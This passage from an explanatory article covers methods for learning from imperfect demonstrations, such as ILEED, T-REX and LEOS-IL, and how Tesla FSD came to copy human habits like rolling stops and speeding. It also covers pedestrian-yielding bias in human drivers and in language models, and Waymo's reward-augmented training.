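where a smaller β makes the weighting stricter. At β = 0.5, an action with an advantage of +0.5 counts about seven times as much as one with −0.5.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, object that such weighting still effectively discards much of the data. They work at Physical Intelligence, a company that trains general-purpose robot models, and their alternative keeps every recording but labels the actions as good or bad. It has three steps:

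1. The robot attempts a task, people record whether it succeeded, and an expert may take over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns from all the recorded runs to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. The robot's network learns to imitate every recorded action, with an extra input that marks whether the action's advantage was high or low. When the robot works, it receives the "high" mark.

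Suppose the second network predicts that folding a shirt will take another 100 steps. Ten steps later it predicts 80, so the robot has made 20 steps' worth of progress in 10, and the advantage is +10. If the robot had dropped the shirt and the prediction had risen to 150, the advantage would have been −60. The robot's network still learns from the drop, but as an example of behavior that gets a low mark. The chess program Maia-2 similarly takes players' ratings as input.

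Amin and colleagues started with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Further training on the robots' own attempts more than doubled hourly completions on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. The company's next model, described in *π0.7* (2026), makes more use of poor data. It trains on failed demonstrations, successful ones with many mistakes, and runs by earlier models, with information about each recording as an extra input.

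### Learning a reward from rankings

Scoring every run requires a measure of success, which many tasks lack. It may be easier to say which of two runs was better. T-REX, a method that Daniel Brown and colleagues published in 2019, trains a network to give a reward to each situation so that better-ranked runs have higher totals. If runs i and j have total rewards R_i and R_j, the network's predicted probability that j is the better one is

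e^(R_j) / (e^(R_i) + e^(R_j)).

If two examples of behaviour have total rewards of 2 and 3, the second has a 73% probability of being ranked higher. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the rankings. Reinforcement learning then looks for behaviour that maximises the learned reward.

Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations can take the robot beyond its best demonstrator. Suppose three operators push a block towards a target a metre away and stop after 10, 20 and 30 centimetres. A network that learns "further is better" from the ranking will reward pushing the block the whole way, although no operator did. But if the better operators also moved faster, the ranking fits "faster is better" equally well, and a robot that extrapolates from that may learn to throw the block.

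D-REX, a successor, produces the rankings automatically. It clones the demonstrators' behavior, runs the clone with increasing random noise added to its actions, and assumes that noisier runs are worse. This assumption is reasonable if the demonstrators are better than random, but it fails for errors they all share. If every operator grips too hard, the run with the least noise repeats that error most reliably, and D-REX ranks it first. A human ranker who noticed the grip could rank that run last.

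### Inferring skill without labels

Both methods also need a simulator or a robot to practise on. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) introduces ILEED, which needs neither practice nor rankings. It learns a policy and the demonstrators' skills together, using only the recordings and a note of who made each one.

Each demonstrator i has a list of numbers ω_i describing their abilities, and each situation s has a list f(s) describing which abilities it calls for. Multiplying the lists entry by entry, adding up and squeezing the result into the range from 0 to 1 gives a skill level ρ_i(s). An operator can therefore be good at grasping and bad at inserting. If there are K possible actions, ILEED assumes that the demonstrator chooses action a with probability

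π_i(a|s) = ρ_i(s) π*(a|s) + (1 − ρ_i(s))/K,

where π* is the ideal policy. An operator with skill 1 follows the ideal policy, and one with skill 0 picks at random. For continuous movements, lower skill means a wider spread around the ideal ones. Training adjusts π*, the abilities and the situation descriptions together, to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

Suppose there are four possible actions. Operators A and B each choose the first 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, while C chooses all four equally often. Plain cloning gives the first action a probability of 73%. ILEED can fit the data exactly with an ideal policy that always takes the first action, a skill of 0.96 for A and B, and a skill of 0 for C. It infers C's low skill from the scatter of C's actions, without any labels showing which operators are skilled.

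ILEED beat the competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, which included simple simulated worlds, robomimic's Square task and chess endgames. Beliaev and colleagues also gave it data from five groups of chess players without their ratings, and its skill estimates ranked the groups correctly.

The robot results are less clear evidence that ILEED sorts good operators from bad. Across seven combinations of operators, ILEED averaged 66% success, compared with 62% for the robomimic network with memory. ILEED's lead was largest, at 7 to 8 percentage points, on recordings from two operators of similar skill. Both methods scored 78% on recordings from all six operators, where there was the most sorting to do.

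In most of the experiments, ILEED estimated a single skill level for each demonstrator, because letting skill vary by situation didn't help. The exception used three simulated demonstrators, each expert at one of three tasks and almost random at the other two. ILEED scored 0.70, the best demonstrator 0.44 and plain cloning 0.10. When all three demonstrators were good at every task, ILEED scored 0.89 and they scored 0.94, so estimating skill can slightly reduce performance when there are no poor demonstrations to correct for.

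### The lone expert

A method that rates people by how well one shared policy explains their actions may favor those who act like the others. It may discard a lone expert, depending on what kinds of mistakes the others make.

In one of Beliaev and colleagues' tests, one demonstrator in ten was competent and the other nine acted almost entirely at random. In a simulated world full of obstacles, plain cloning scored 0.18 and ILEED scored 0.91. The expert was easy to find because the other nine disagreed with one another.

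The five pharmacists from the first section are a harder case. The careful one phones the doctor about a clashing prescription 95% of the time, and the other four do so 20% of the time. With two possible actions, ILEED's formula models a person with no skill as a coin toss. It can fit the other four exactly and model the careful pharmacist as a coin toss, or fit her exactly and model each of the other four as a coin toss. The first option loses 0.49 in average log-probability and the second loses 4 × 0.19 = 0.77, so ILEED would select the first. Its policy would phone at most 20% of the time, whereas plain cloning would phone 35% of the time.

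Against only two careless colleagues, the careful pharmacist would win even though they outnumber her, since 2 × 0.19 is less than 0.49 and her behaviour is more consistent than theirs. Evidence from other prescriptions can also help. If it had already fixed her skill at 0.95 and her four colleagues' at 0.5, the best-fitting policy would phone about 41% of the time, which is better than cloning but far below her own rate.

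### When nine actions in ten are bad

In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) address errors that demonstrators share. They assume that every demonstrator mixes the same good policy with the same bad one, in different proportions. Their method, LEOS-IL, first trains a network to predict which demonstrator took each action. If one person acts well 90% of the time and another 10%, good actions come mostly from the first and bad ones mostly from the second, so the predictions help sort the actions into two groups. The method alternates between sorting the actions and re-estimating each person's mix of the two policies. It then uses the sorting as a reward for reinforcement learning in a simulator, and keeps correcting the sorting as the learner practises.

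The hardest test used six simulated demonstrators, which controlled simulated bodies that had to walk, run or swim. Their actions were good between 5% and 15% of the time. The bad actions all came from one half-trained policy, so the errors were shared rather than random. The table shows the rewards.

| Body | Shared bad policy | ILEED | LEOS-IL | Trained on good actions only | Good policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
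| Ant | 1,266 | 1,377 | 5,932 | 5,542 | 6,766 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,030 | 3,768 | 7,335 | 9,194 | 15,948 |
| Swimmer | 42 | 34 | 195 | 244 | 340 |
| Walker2d | 554 | 605 | 2,962 | 3,533 | 5,639 |

ILEED scored close to the bad policy, as expected if it mistook common behaviour for ideal behaviour. But when half the actions were good, it scored even lower on three of the four bodies and only slightly higher on the fourth, the Ant. Pan and colleagues also blame its inability to practise and its sensitivity to how it represents situations. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of conformity.

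LEOS-IL did much better, but it was given extra information. It sorts actions into two groups but cannot tell which group is good, so an expert checks a few actions and the method swaps the labels if they are reversed. Pan and colleagues used five such checks and found that one worked about as well. They also told the method roughly what share of the actions to treat as good, using the true share. The Ant scored 5,932 with the correct share of 10%, 3,663 with 15%, and 1,757 with 20%. Setting the share too low did little harm, as the Ant still scored 5,888 with 5%. A developer with real recordings would not know the true share and should guess low.

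One check is enough only because the simulated demonstrators shared a single bad policy. Real operators may share several unrelated bad habits. The pharmacists' recordings would show that one person makes a disproportionate share of the phone calls, but someone would still have to establish that she is right to phone, and that would not show whose doses are correct. The outside signal has to cover each kind of situation in which the demonstrators disagree. It can be an expert's ruling, a ranking by someone who knows the task, or a record of what happened afterwards.

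If all the demonstrators make the same mistake, the developer can't find it by looking for disagreements between their recordings, and has to rely on results or an outside expert. Results help only if they include the harm in question. Robomimic mostly measured whether the arm finished its task, and by that measure an arm that fits the nut but swings too close to someone's face has succeeded. Mandlekar and colleagues left safety to later work.

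## Tesla's training on customers' driving

Tesla has trained its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), mostly on recordings of its customers' driving. It chooses among those recordings, whereas robot researchers can choose the demonstrators themselves. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates on ordinary roads while the driver watches and remains legally responsible. The system has come into conflict with regulators for rolling through stop signs and exceeding the speed limit, both common habits of human drivers. Because many drivers make the same errors, adding more customers' driving to the training data does not remove them.

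### Stop signs before and after the neural network

FSD's first rolling stops came from an exception to traffic law that Tesla's engineers wrote deliberately, not from imitation. In 2020 Tesla added a function that let a car go through an all-way stop, a junction with a stop sign on every approach, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). According to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*, the driver had to have enabled the function, the car had to detect no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction, visibility had to be good enough, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. In early 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the function with a software update. It knew of no crashes or injuries from rolling stops, but accepted that they might raise the risk of a collision.

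A year later, Tesla could no longer solve the problem by deleting a function. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) describes a live-streamed drive that August by Musk and Ashok Elluswamy, who led Tesla's driver-assistance software. Musk said that version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of C++ code, while version 12 had almost none, and no code for halting at stop signs. Version 12 instead used a neural network trained on videos of human driving. At one junction the car slowed down but drove over the painted stop marker without halting. Elluswamy said that only 0.5% of drivers in Tesla's data fully stop at stop signs. Musk said that Tesla had specially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

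The 0.5% figure comes from a spoken remark, and any such figure depends heavily on whether slowing to 1 mph counts as stopping. But even if the true share were 5%, a cloned policy would still learn to roll rather than stop.

Suppose a developer keeps every recording and counts each full stop w times in the training total. Full stops then make up

0.005w / (0.005w + 0.995)

of the training signal at stop signs. They reach half of it at w = 199, 90% at w = 1,791 and 99% at w = 19,701.

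The effect on the car depends on how the network chooses an action from what it has learned. At w = 199, a network that picks actions at random according to their learned probabilities stops half the time. A network that outputs the average speed never stops. If the rolling drivers cross the line at 6 mph, it crosses at 3 mph. A network that always takes the most probable action never stops when w is below 199 and always stops when w is above it. Without the extra weight, lowering the sampling temperature makes full stops even rarer. At T = 0.5, the chance of one falls from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 40,000.

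A developer could instead discard the rolling stops. This would reduce a million recordings at stop signs to 5,000, a loss that a company with a large fleet can tolerate. But many drivers who stop fully probably do so because a car or a pedestrian is crossing, so the network might learn to stop for traffic and ignore the sign. It also needs examples of full stops at empty junctions, and these are even rarer.

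Stop signs were still among FSD's weaker points two years later. Tesla's *Article 39*, its safety evidence for European regulators, includes repeated drives through six European cities between June and November 2025. The cars passed 2,516 of 2,707 stop-sign tests (92.9%), the second-lowest rate among 24 kinds of interaction, compared with 99.7% at pedestrian crossings. A test counted as failed if the Tesla-trained safety driver took over to keep the car safe or prevent a traffic violation. The score therefore depends partly on what that driver accepts as a stop, and the total does not show how many of the 191 failures were rolling stops.

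### Grading the clips

Tesla selected which examples of its customers' driving to imitate. The blogger Philip Greenspun quotes a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk that describes how the company chose its training videos in early 2023. Human labellers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, watched and graded clips. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do", and Tesla trained the network on those clips. A Tesla engineer named Shroff, asked whether the network would only be as good as the average driver, said no, because it learned only from situations that people had handled well. The team found that the network needed at least a million clips to work well and became very good after a million and a half.

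This resembles the filtering in the robomimic test, but Tesla's labellers had to judge whether a few seconds of driving were good, whereas anyone could check whether the can was in the bin in the robomimic test.

Labellers can spot errors such as swerving, tailgating, late braking and drifting out of a lane. Discarding those clips removes much of the noise from tired or distracted drivers. But labellers cannot see a danger that never materialised. A driver who passes a parked van too fast looks competent unless a child steps out from behind it. Suppose this habit raises the chance of a crash from one in a million passes to two in a million. Nobody could detect that difference by grading clips, because nearly every pass ends well with or without the habit. Detecting it would take crash records from many millions of passes.

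Labellers may also overlook faults that they share with the drivers. If hardly any drivers stop fully, most labellers probably don't either, and they might well give five stars to a smooth roll through an empty junction. Tesla's need for special training on full stops suggests that ordinary grading had not filtered out rolling stops.

A passenger's rating mostly reflects comfort, which overlaps with safety because gentle braking often means the driver noticed a hazard early. But sometimes the safer action is slower or more annoying, such as stopping at an empty junction or driving at 30 km/h on a wide, quiet street, and a passenger in a hurry may prefer a driver who does neither. Musk's instruction would therefore tend to select drivers who are attentive and courteous, but not necessarily law-abiding.

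Tesla has also recorded drivers it selected and trained. *Article 39* reports that trained operators manually drove nearly 2 million miles in Europe to collect training data that the company calls "Golden Manual" data. Their influence depends on how heavily their recordings are weighted relative to customers' recordings, and on whether they keep to the speed limit when surrounding traffic exceeds it.

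### The request to exceed the limit

European Union law lets a national authority approve technology that breaks existing vehicle rules if the maker shows it is at least as safe. In its filing under this procedure, Tesla describes a network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". Tesla argues that such a network is incompatible with rules written for deterministic systems, and asks for five exemptions from the United Nations regulation on driver assistance. The fifth would let the car exceed the detected speed limit to match the surrounding traffic.

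The European version had two functions that could take a car over the speed limit. Contextual speed raises the car's maximum to suit the traffic. The speed offset lets the driver set a maximum above the detected limit, originally by up to 50%. According to Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, Tesla justifies the offset by saying that the car sometimes misreads a limit and would otherwise drive too slowly, and that a car that keeps strictly to the limit could disrupt faster traffic. In the United States, drivers can choose among modes called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal (2026), but Tesla does not offer these in Europe.

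To support the fifth exemption, Tesla randomly selected 708 moments from its European test drives when contextual speed had raised the maximum, the car was exceeding the detected limit, and another vehicle was nearby going the same way. It dropped those below 25 km/h, which left 680. In 668 of them, or 98%, the car was going no faster than the median speed of the vehicles around it. In the other 12, it was going slightly faster than the median but no faster than the fastest vehicle.

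This shows that the function did not make the car race ahead of traffic, but it is weak evidence that the speeds were safe. A car in a queue cannot go faster than the vehicle in front for long, so staying near the median is partly automatic. If everyone drives at 45 km/h past a school where the limit is 30, a car driving at 45 passes the test. Tesla also concludes that the function corrects for wrongly detected limits. But Tesla selected the moments by comparing the car's speed with the detected limit, and that comparison cannot distinguish a corrected mistake from ordinary speeding.

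### Whether matching traffic is safer

The argument for matching traffic is that crashes between vehicles come partly from differences in speed. If the next lane has 20 cars per kilometre, all going 20 km/h faster than yours, 400 pass you every hour. If they are only 5 km/h faster, 100 do. Each pass is a chance for someone to misjudge a gap, and on a road with one lane each way, the drivers behind you may overtake into oncoming traffic.

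David Solomon's classic 1964 study of American rural highways found that drivers near the average speed had the fewest crashes, and that both slower and faster drivers had more. Critics replied that many of the slow cars were turning or joining the road, so the manoeuvre may have caused the crash rather than a choice to drive slowly. In 1997, Craig Kloeden and colleagues in Adelaide avoided much of this problem by comparing cars in injury crashes with cars travelling freely past the same places in 60 km/h zones. They found that the risk roughly doubled with every 5 km/h above 60, and found no extra risk for cars going slower than the rest. This favours obeying the limit over matching traffic, at least in towns.

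The argument is weakest for pedestrians, because their risk depends on the car's actual speed, not its speed relative to other cars. If a car takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it stops from 30 km/h in about 13 metres. From 44 km/h, it has barely begun to brake by that point and would hit someone standing there at about 42 km/h. A computer that reacts in half a second could stop the car from 30 km/h in about 9 metres, but from 44 km/h the car would still hit someone at that distance at about 37 km/h.

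Cars that match the speed of traffic also influence it, because other drivers match them. On a single-lane street, a car that keeps to the speed limit annoys the drivers behind it but also slows them down. If many cars instead copy the prevailing speed, they help maintain it.

### What the collision figures show

Tesla's broader case is based on crash rates. In North America, cars using FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions and 48% to 59% fewer minor ones per mile than manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking, depending on the type of road. The advantage was smaller, at 13% to 29%, in one set of comparisons between cars using FSD in North America and manually driven Teslas in Europe.

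Tesla acknowledges in the filing that the main weakness of these comparisons is that drivers choose when to use FSD. It does not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, except by separating types of road. If people switch FSD off in snow or at an awkward junction, those more dangerous miles count as manual driving. Tesla therefore calls the results observational associations, not causal estimates. The results also come from cars supervised by a person, so they cannot show how safely the network would drive alone.

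Tesla's test drivers covered about a million miles in Europe with FSD and had no collisions that the company blames on the system. But a true rate as high as three per million miles would still produce no such collisions over that distance about one time in twenty. The filing also records no collisions in the nearly 2 million miles that they drove manually. These drives are therefore no evidence that FSD is safer or more dangerous than a trained driver.

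*Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) says Reuters reported in June 2026 that independent researchers considered the safety figures Tesla gave regulators misleading. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, rejected this criticism. According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW compared European test drives using FSD with recent Teslas without it, had its own experts review Tesla's statistics and spent more than 3,000 hours on its own tests. That answers part of the objection, since RDW considers the American and European software not directly comparable. RDW also reported that nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with FSD since its approval "without any relevant incidents", but did not explain what makes an incident relevant.

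### What the regulators decided

RDW approved FSD on 10 April 2026, including contextual speed and the 50% offset. Other EU countries could recognise its decision at once or wait for a vote by all member states. Several countries objected to the speeding. The Reuters story in Claims Journal quotes a Swedish official who expected Sweden to vote in favour only if Tesla removed the function. Traficom pointed out that the offset helps drivers who simply want to speed, and that speeding is already very common in Finland. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, urged governments to reject two of the system's speed functions in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026).

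Germany proposed a compromise. Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*, reports that the German transport ministry agreed with Tesla in September on an offset of up to 10% and announced this in October, conceding that driving slightly over the limit can sometimes smooth traffic. On 3 November, RDW approved cutting the maximum offset from 50% to 10%. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, says Tesla requested the change, whereas Martins (2026), in *Tesla reduz velocidade do FSD/TAD na Europa*, says RDW demanded it. The offset now resets to zero whenever the car starts. 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), a Chinese news report on the decision, reports that the other speed functions are off by default. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

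So RDW still lets the car exceed the limit, but by much less, and only if the driver asks for it each time. About a dozen countries had given provisional approval by mid-November. EU-wide approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), dated 1 December, gives 15 December as a possible date for the vote. According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the European Commission wants further safety changes before then.

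### Copied habits and perception failures

Some of FSD's traffic violations have causes other than copying people. In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened investigation PE25012 into traffic violations by cars using FSD. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most of the reports concern cars that drove through red lights or entered oncoming lanes.

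Drivers seldom do these things on purpose, and a labeller would surely reject a clip of a driver doing so. Some complaints also allege that the car's screen showed the wrong colour for the traffic light, which points to a failure of perception. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, a pattern that scattered human carelessness would not explain. Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there.

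Imitation could still have contributed in a less obvious way. In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car seems to have come to a complete stop and then driven on. American drivers often stop at a red light and then lawfully turn right. A network that learned to stop and then go, but not when going is allowed, could run a red light even if every driver it learned from obeyed the law. NHTSA has not said this happened.

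To separate these explanations, an investigator needs to know what the system detected as well as what the car did. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent that December, required Tesla to provide a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline had to include which signals and signs the system detected, whether it detected them correctly, whether they conflicted with its map, and what it planned to do. By then NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, some of which may overlap. The investigation was still open in June 2026, when ETSC cited it in a letter to European transport ministers.

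A Belgian test shows how hard it can be to tell whether a car is speeding because it copied human drivers or because it misread a sign. In July 2026 the road-safety group Johanna.be drove a Tesla Model 3 for about 400 km over three days, with the speed offset at zero and contextual speed switched off. Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026) reports that the car exceeded the 30 km/h limit on 16 of 29 stretches of Brussels street. Its highest speeds on those stretches averaged 44 km/h. (Some later coverage wrongly gives this as its average speed.) It also exceeded the 20 km/h limit in 5 of 12 residential zones.

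On about 90% of the 30 km/h stretches, the screen displayed a limit that was too high. Sometimes it briefly showed 30 and then went back to 50. A car that peaks at 44 km/h is within a limit of 50, so the main fault seems to lie in how the system reads signs or combines them with other information, such as its map.

But the wrong limit cannot be the whole explanation. It appeared on about 26 stretches and the car sped on only 16, so on about ten it stayed within 30 km/h even though the screen showed a higher limit. Traffic or a junction may have slowed it there, or the network may have learned how fast people drive on streets that look like that. The limit only sets a maximum, and below it the car may copy human drivers' speed as much as it copies their steering. Johanna.be could test this by measuring how fast people drive on the same 29 stretches.

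The car also kept trying to overtake cyclists on Belgian cycle streets, where drivers must stay behind them. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the group's finding that the car did not display the correct speed limit on any of the six cycle streets it tested. Overtaking cyclists is legal and normal on most roads, so the network may have carried the habit over to cycle streets because its training included few of them.

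| Violation | Could it come from copying drivers? | Evidence of another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling stops, 2020–2022 | No | Tesla designed the function |
| Rolling stops, 2023 | Yes, if almost nobody stops fully | None reported |
| Exceeding the detected limit in traffic | Yes | Tesla also provides functions that allow it |
| Speeding in 30 km/h zones | Partly | The screen usually displayed too high a limit |
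| Overtaking on cycle streets | Yes, from roads where it is legal | The car displayed the wrong limit on all six |
| Running red lights | Rarely, unless the network misapplies a lawful habit | Some complaints of wrongly displayed signals |
| Entering oncoming lanes | Rarely | Cars crossed markings and ignored wrong-way signs |

The right fix depends on the cause of the error. Adding full stops to the training data can correct a rolling stop that the car copied from human drivers, but better demonstrators cannot help a car that misreads a 30 km/h zone as a 50 km/h zone. The new 10% cap does not help either, because it applies to the limit the car detects. In a 30 km/h zone, the cap allows 33 km/h if the car reads the sign correctly, but 55 km/h if it detects a limit of 50.

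Johanna.be also found that the car was generally courteous to pedestrians and cyclists and gave way to them. A network trained on five-star drivers might well be courteous and still drive too fast, although in Brussels the misread speed limits alone would explain much of the speeding.

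## Pedestrian crossings, driver bias and Waymo

Many drivers do not stop for people waiting at crossings, and stop less readily for some people than others. A car trained to copy them could learn both habits. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, once relied heavily on recordings of human driving. It now also trains its cars on their own driving and with rewards in simulation. It still has to decide how closely the cars should follow local custom at a crossing.

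### How drivers treat different pedestrians

*Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, 2014) describes an experiment at a marked crossing without traffic lights in Portland, Oregon. Three Black men and three white men, all in their twenties with similar builds and identical clothes, took turns stepping up to the kerb and waiting for a car to stop. Observers out of drivers' sight timed 88 crossings.

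The Black men waited an average of 9.79 seconds, 32% longer than the white men's 7.40. On average, two cars passed a Black man before one stopped, compared with one for a white man. The first car stopped 49% of the time for Black men and 56% of the time for white men, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The disparity was clearer among later cars, and Goddard and colleagues suggest that drivers copied those ahead of them.

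With only three men in each group, one man's posture or eye contact could account for part of the difference. Oregon law requires drivers to stop only once a pedestrian has stepped into the crossing. Because the men stayed on the kerb, the experiment measured drivers' courtesy rather than their obedience to the law.

*Walking While Black* (Kahn, 2017), a follow-up study, reports what happened when the city painted a crossing at a Portland junction. Every junction in Oregon legally counts as a crossing, but before the painting a car stopped in only about 18% of trials, and the first car stopped in fewer than 3%. Afterwards more drivers stopped, but more cars passed Black men, and drivers who stopped left Black pedestrians less space. When almost no drivers stop, they have little opportunity to discriminate. A developer who checked only for equal treatment might therefore choose to imitate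 the drivers who rarely stopped for anyone.

For *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors*, Haddad, Podnar and colleagues filmed two junctions in Austin, Texas, in 2024, one for 18 days and the other for 36. Research assistants watched the footage and recorded each pedestrian's apparent age, sex, skin tone and any signs of homelessness, such as a shopping cart full of belongings. Drivers failed to yield in 13.3% of the 2,767 encounters analysed, either by breaking a legal duty to give way or by not taking reasonable care to avoid someone already in the road.

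| Comparison | Drivers who failed to yield | Relative increase after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Light skin / medium / dark | 12.5% / 16.2% / 16.9% | 22% for medium or dark |
| Women / men | 12.0% / 14.0% | 22% |
| Young adults / people over 40 | 11.5% / 23.2% | 85% |
| No signs of homelessness / visible signs | 12.7% / 39.7% | 113% |
| Obeyed crossing rules / broke them | 12.4% / 34.8% | 150% |

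The last column comes from a statistical model that accounts for the other traits, the time of day and whether the pedestrian broke a crossing rule. The estimates for skin tone and sex are only just statistically significant, and the 39.7% figure is based on only about 58 encounters. Other differences between the groups, such as walking speed, could also have affected the results.

### What a copy of these drivers would do

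Chandra Bhat, who led the Austin study, predicts in UT Austin's *Unyielding Bias* (2025) that a driverless car trained on this footage would yield less to men, people with darker skin and people who look homeless. The prediction is right for a network that detects those traits and picks actions at random according to their learned probabilities. But drivers yielded to every group in the table more than half the time, so a network that was given only a pedestrian's group and always took the most probable action would yield to everyone.

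The same network could also turn a moderate bias into an absolute one. In Haddad and colleagues' model, the probability that a driver fails to yield is

The logistic formula is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −2.384 + 0.238 (if male) + 1.210 (if breaking a crossing rule) + 0.985 (if showing signs of homelessness).

For a young, light-skinned man who breaks a crossing rule while crossing alone in the afternoon, z is −0.936 and the probability that the driver doesn't yield is 28%. If he also shows signs of homelessness, z is 0.049 and the probability is 51%. A network that always took the most probable action would yield to the first man every time and never to the second. The 51% is very uncertain because the study recorded few encounters like the second man's, but a small difference near 50% is enough to change the network's action.

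### Language models deciding whether to stop

Some researchers want to use general-purpose language models to guide driving, because their training covers many situations that are rare in driving data. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FairYield, a benchmark that tests whether such models treat some pedestrians differently from others.

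They began with photographs of pedestrians about to cross in front of a car. An AI model described each scene in up to five sentences. The researchers removed any mention of gender and discarded descriptions that implied the driver had to stop, which left 3,157 scenarios. They then added traits such as gender, religion or disability, singly or in pairs, and compared the models' decisions about stopping. Everything else in the scenario stayed the same, so any change in the decision came from the added words.

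| Model | Median stop rate | Differences between pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | About 70% | 61% for women, 92% with no gender given, 10% for paralysed people |
| Llama-3.1 | Almost 100% | 95% for paralysed people, at least 99.6% for the other disability categories |
| Mistral | Almost 100% | 98% for women, 97% for men, lower with no gender given |
| GPT-4o | Almost 100% | Mostly not significant; some of about half a percentage point, including between religions |

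Yoldas and colleagues counted only each model's more probable answer, which may exaggerate some of these gaps and can hide bias in a model that leans strongly towards stopping. The low rates for paralysed people may also partly reflect confusion, since the scenarios describe pedestrians starting to cross.

Photographs need a different test, because two that differ only in the pedestrian's appearance are hard to find. Yoldas and colleagues first asked each model whether the pedestrian intended to cross and whether the car had to stop for them to cross safely. If a model answered yes to both, they asked it whether the car should stop and, separately, asked it to guess the pedestrian's traits. GPT-4o refused to guess, so they excluded that model.

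The other models often gave inconsistent answers. After answering that the car needed to stop, Qwen-3-VL typically chose to stop only 30% of the time, SPHINX 15%, Qwen-2.5-VL 8% and LLaVA-NeXT 1%. This inconsistency is a more basic safety problem than the differences between groups. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of the people it classified as having fair white skin and none of those it classified as having dark skin. SPHINX stopped for 20% of the people it classified as Black and 10% of those it classified as white. These group comparisons are weaker evidence than the text results because the photographs also differ in traffic, distance and lighting.

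The results show bias, but they don't show that the models learned it from human drivers. Qwen-3 stopped least often for women, whereas drivers in Austin yielded to women more often than to men. SPHINX favored Black pedestrians, the opposite of what the Portland experiment found. Yoldas and colleagues did not trace the biases to any training data and left their causes to future work. None of the models was driving a car, and all are well behind the best models of late 2026. All but GPT-4o had only about 7 to 13 billion parameters.

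### Adding a reward to imitation

Waymo's researchers were already trying to improve on pure imitation in 2022. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a simulated car on more than 100,000 miles of expert human driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second clips. Their method maximises

expected total reward + λ × average log π(a|s) over the recorded actions,

where λ sets how much imitation counts. The reward discourages crashes and leaving the road. If the nearest vehicle is d metres away, the first part of the reward is min(d − 1, 0), which is −0.6 at a distance of 40 centimetres and zero at a metre or more. The second part penalises the car for driving within a metre of the road's edge or beyond it.

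Lu and colleagues also used a model that estimates how likely each clip is to lead to a collision or near miss. The table shows results for networks trained on the most difficult 10% of clips. A failure means the car collided or left the road, and progress is the distance it covered as a share of the distance the human driver covered.

| Training method | Failures on the hardest 1% | Failures on all clips | Progress on all clips |
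|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Reward and cloning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest clips, combining reward and cloning led to 38% fewer failures than the better of the two imitation methods. It had no advantage over that method on ordinary driving, and the car covered less ground. A small extra reward for progress made the car cover more ground with little loss of safety, but a large one made it less safe. Designers can therefore make a car more assertive by adjusting this reward, without recording new drivers.

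Neither part of the reward covers right of way, so the car isn't penalized for driving past a waiting pedestrian as long as it keeps clear of other vehicles and the road's edge. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their car follows traffic rules only because it imitates people who do, and that this caused a small number of failures.

The car also could not learn in the simulator to yield more often than its demonstrators did, because the other road users there replayed their recorded movements whatever the car did. If a pedestrian had stayed on the kerb because the real driver didn't stop, the simulated pedestrian would stay there even if the car stopped, so stopping would delay the car without helping anyone.

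### How Waymo trains its cars now

Waymo has since changed both the simulator and the source of its data. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in a simulator, guided by a model called the Critic that evaluates the car's driving. The Critic also reviews real journeys and flags poor driving, and Waymo generates better alternatives to train on. The company says its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual driving data. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that simulated traffic now reacts to the car, and that the Critic looks for unsafe or illegal driving as well as uncomfortable braking. A separate onboard system checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it.

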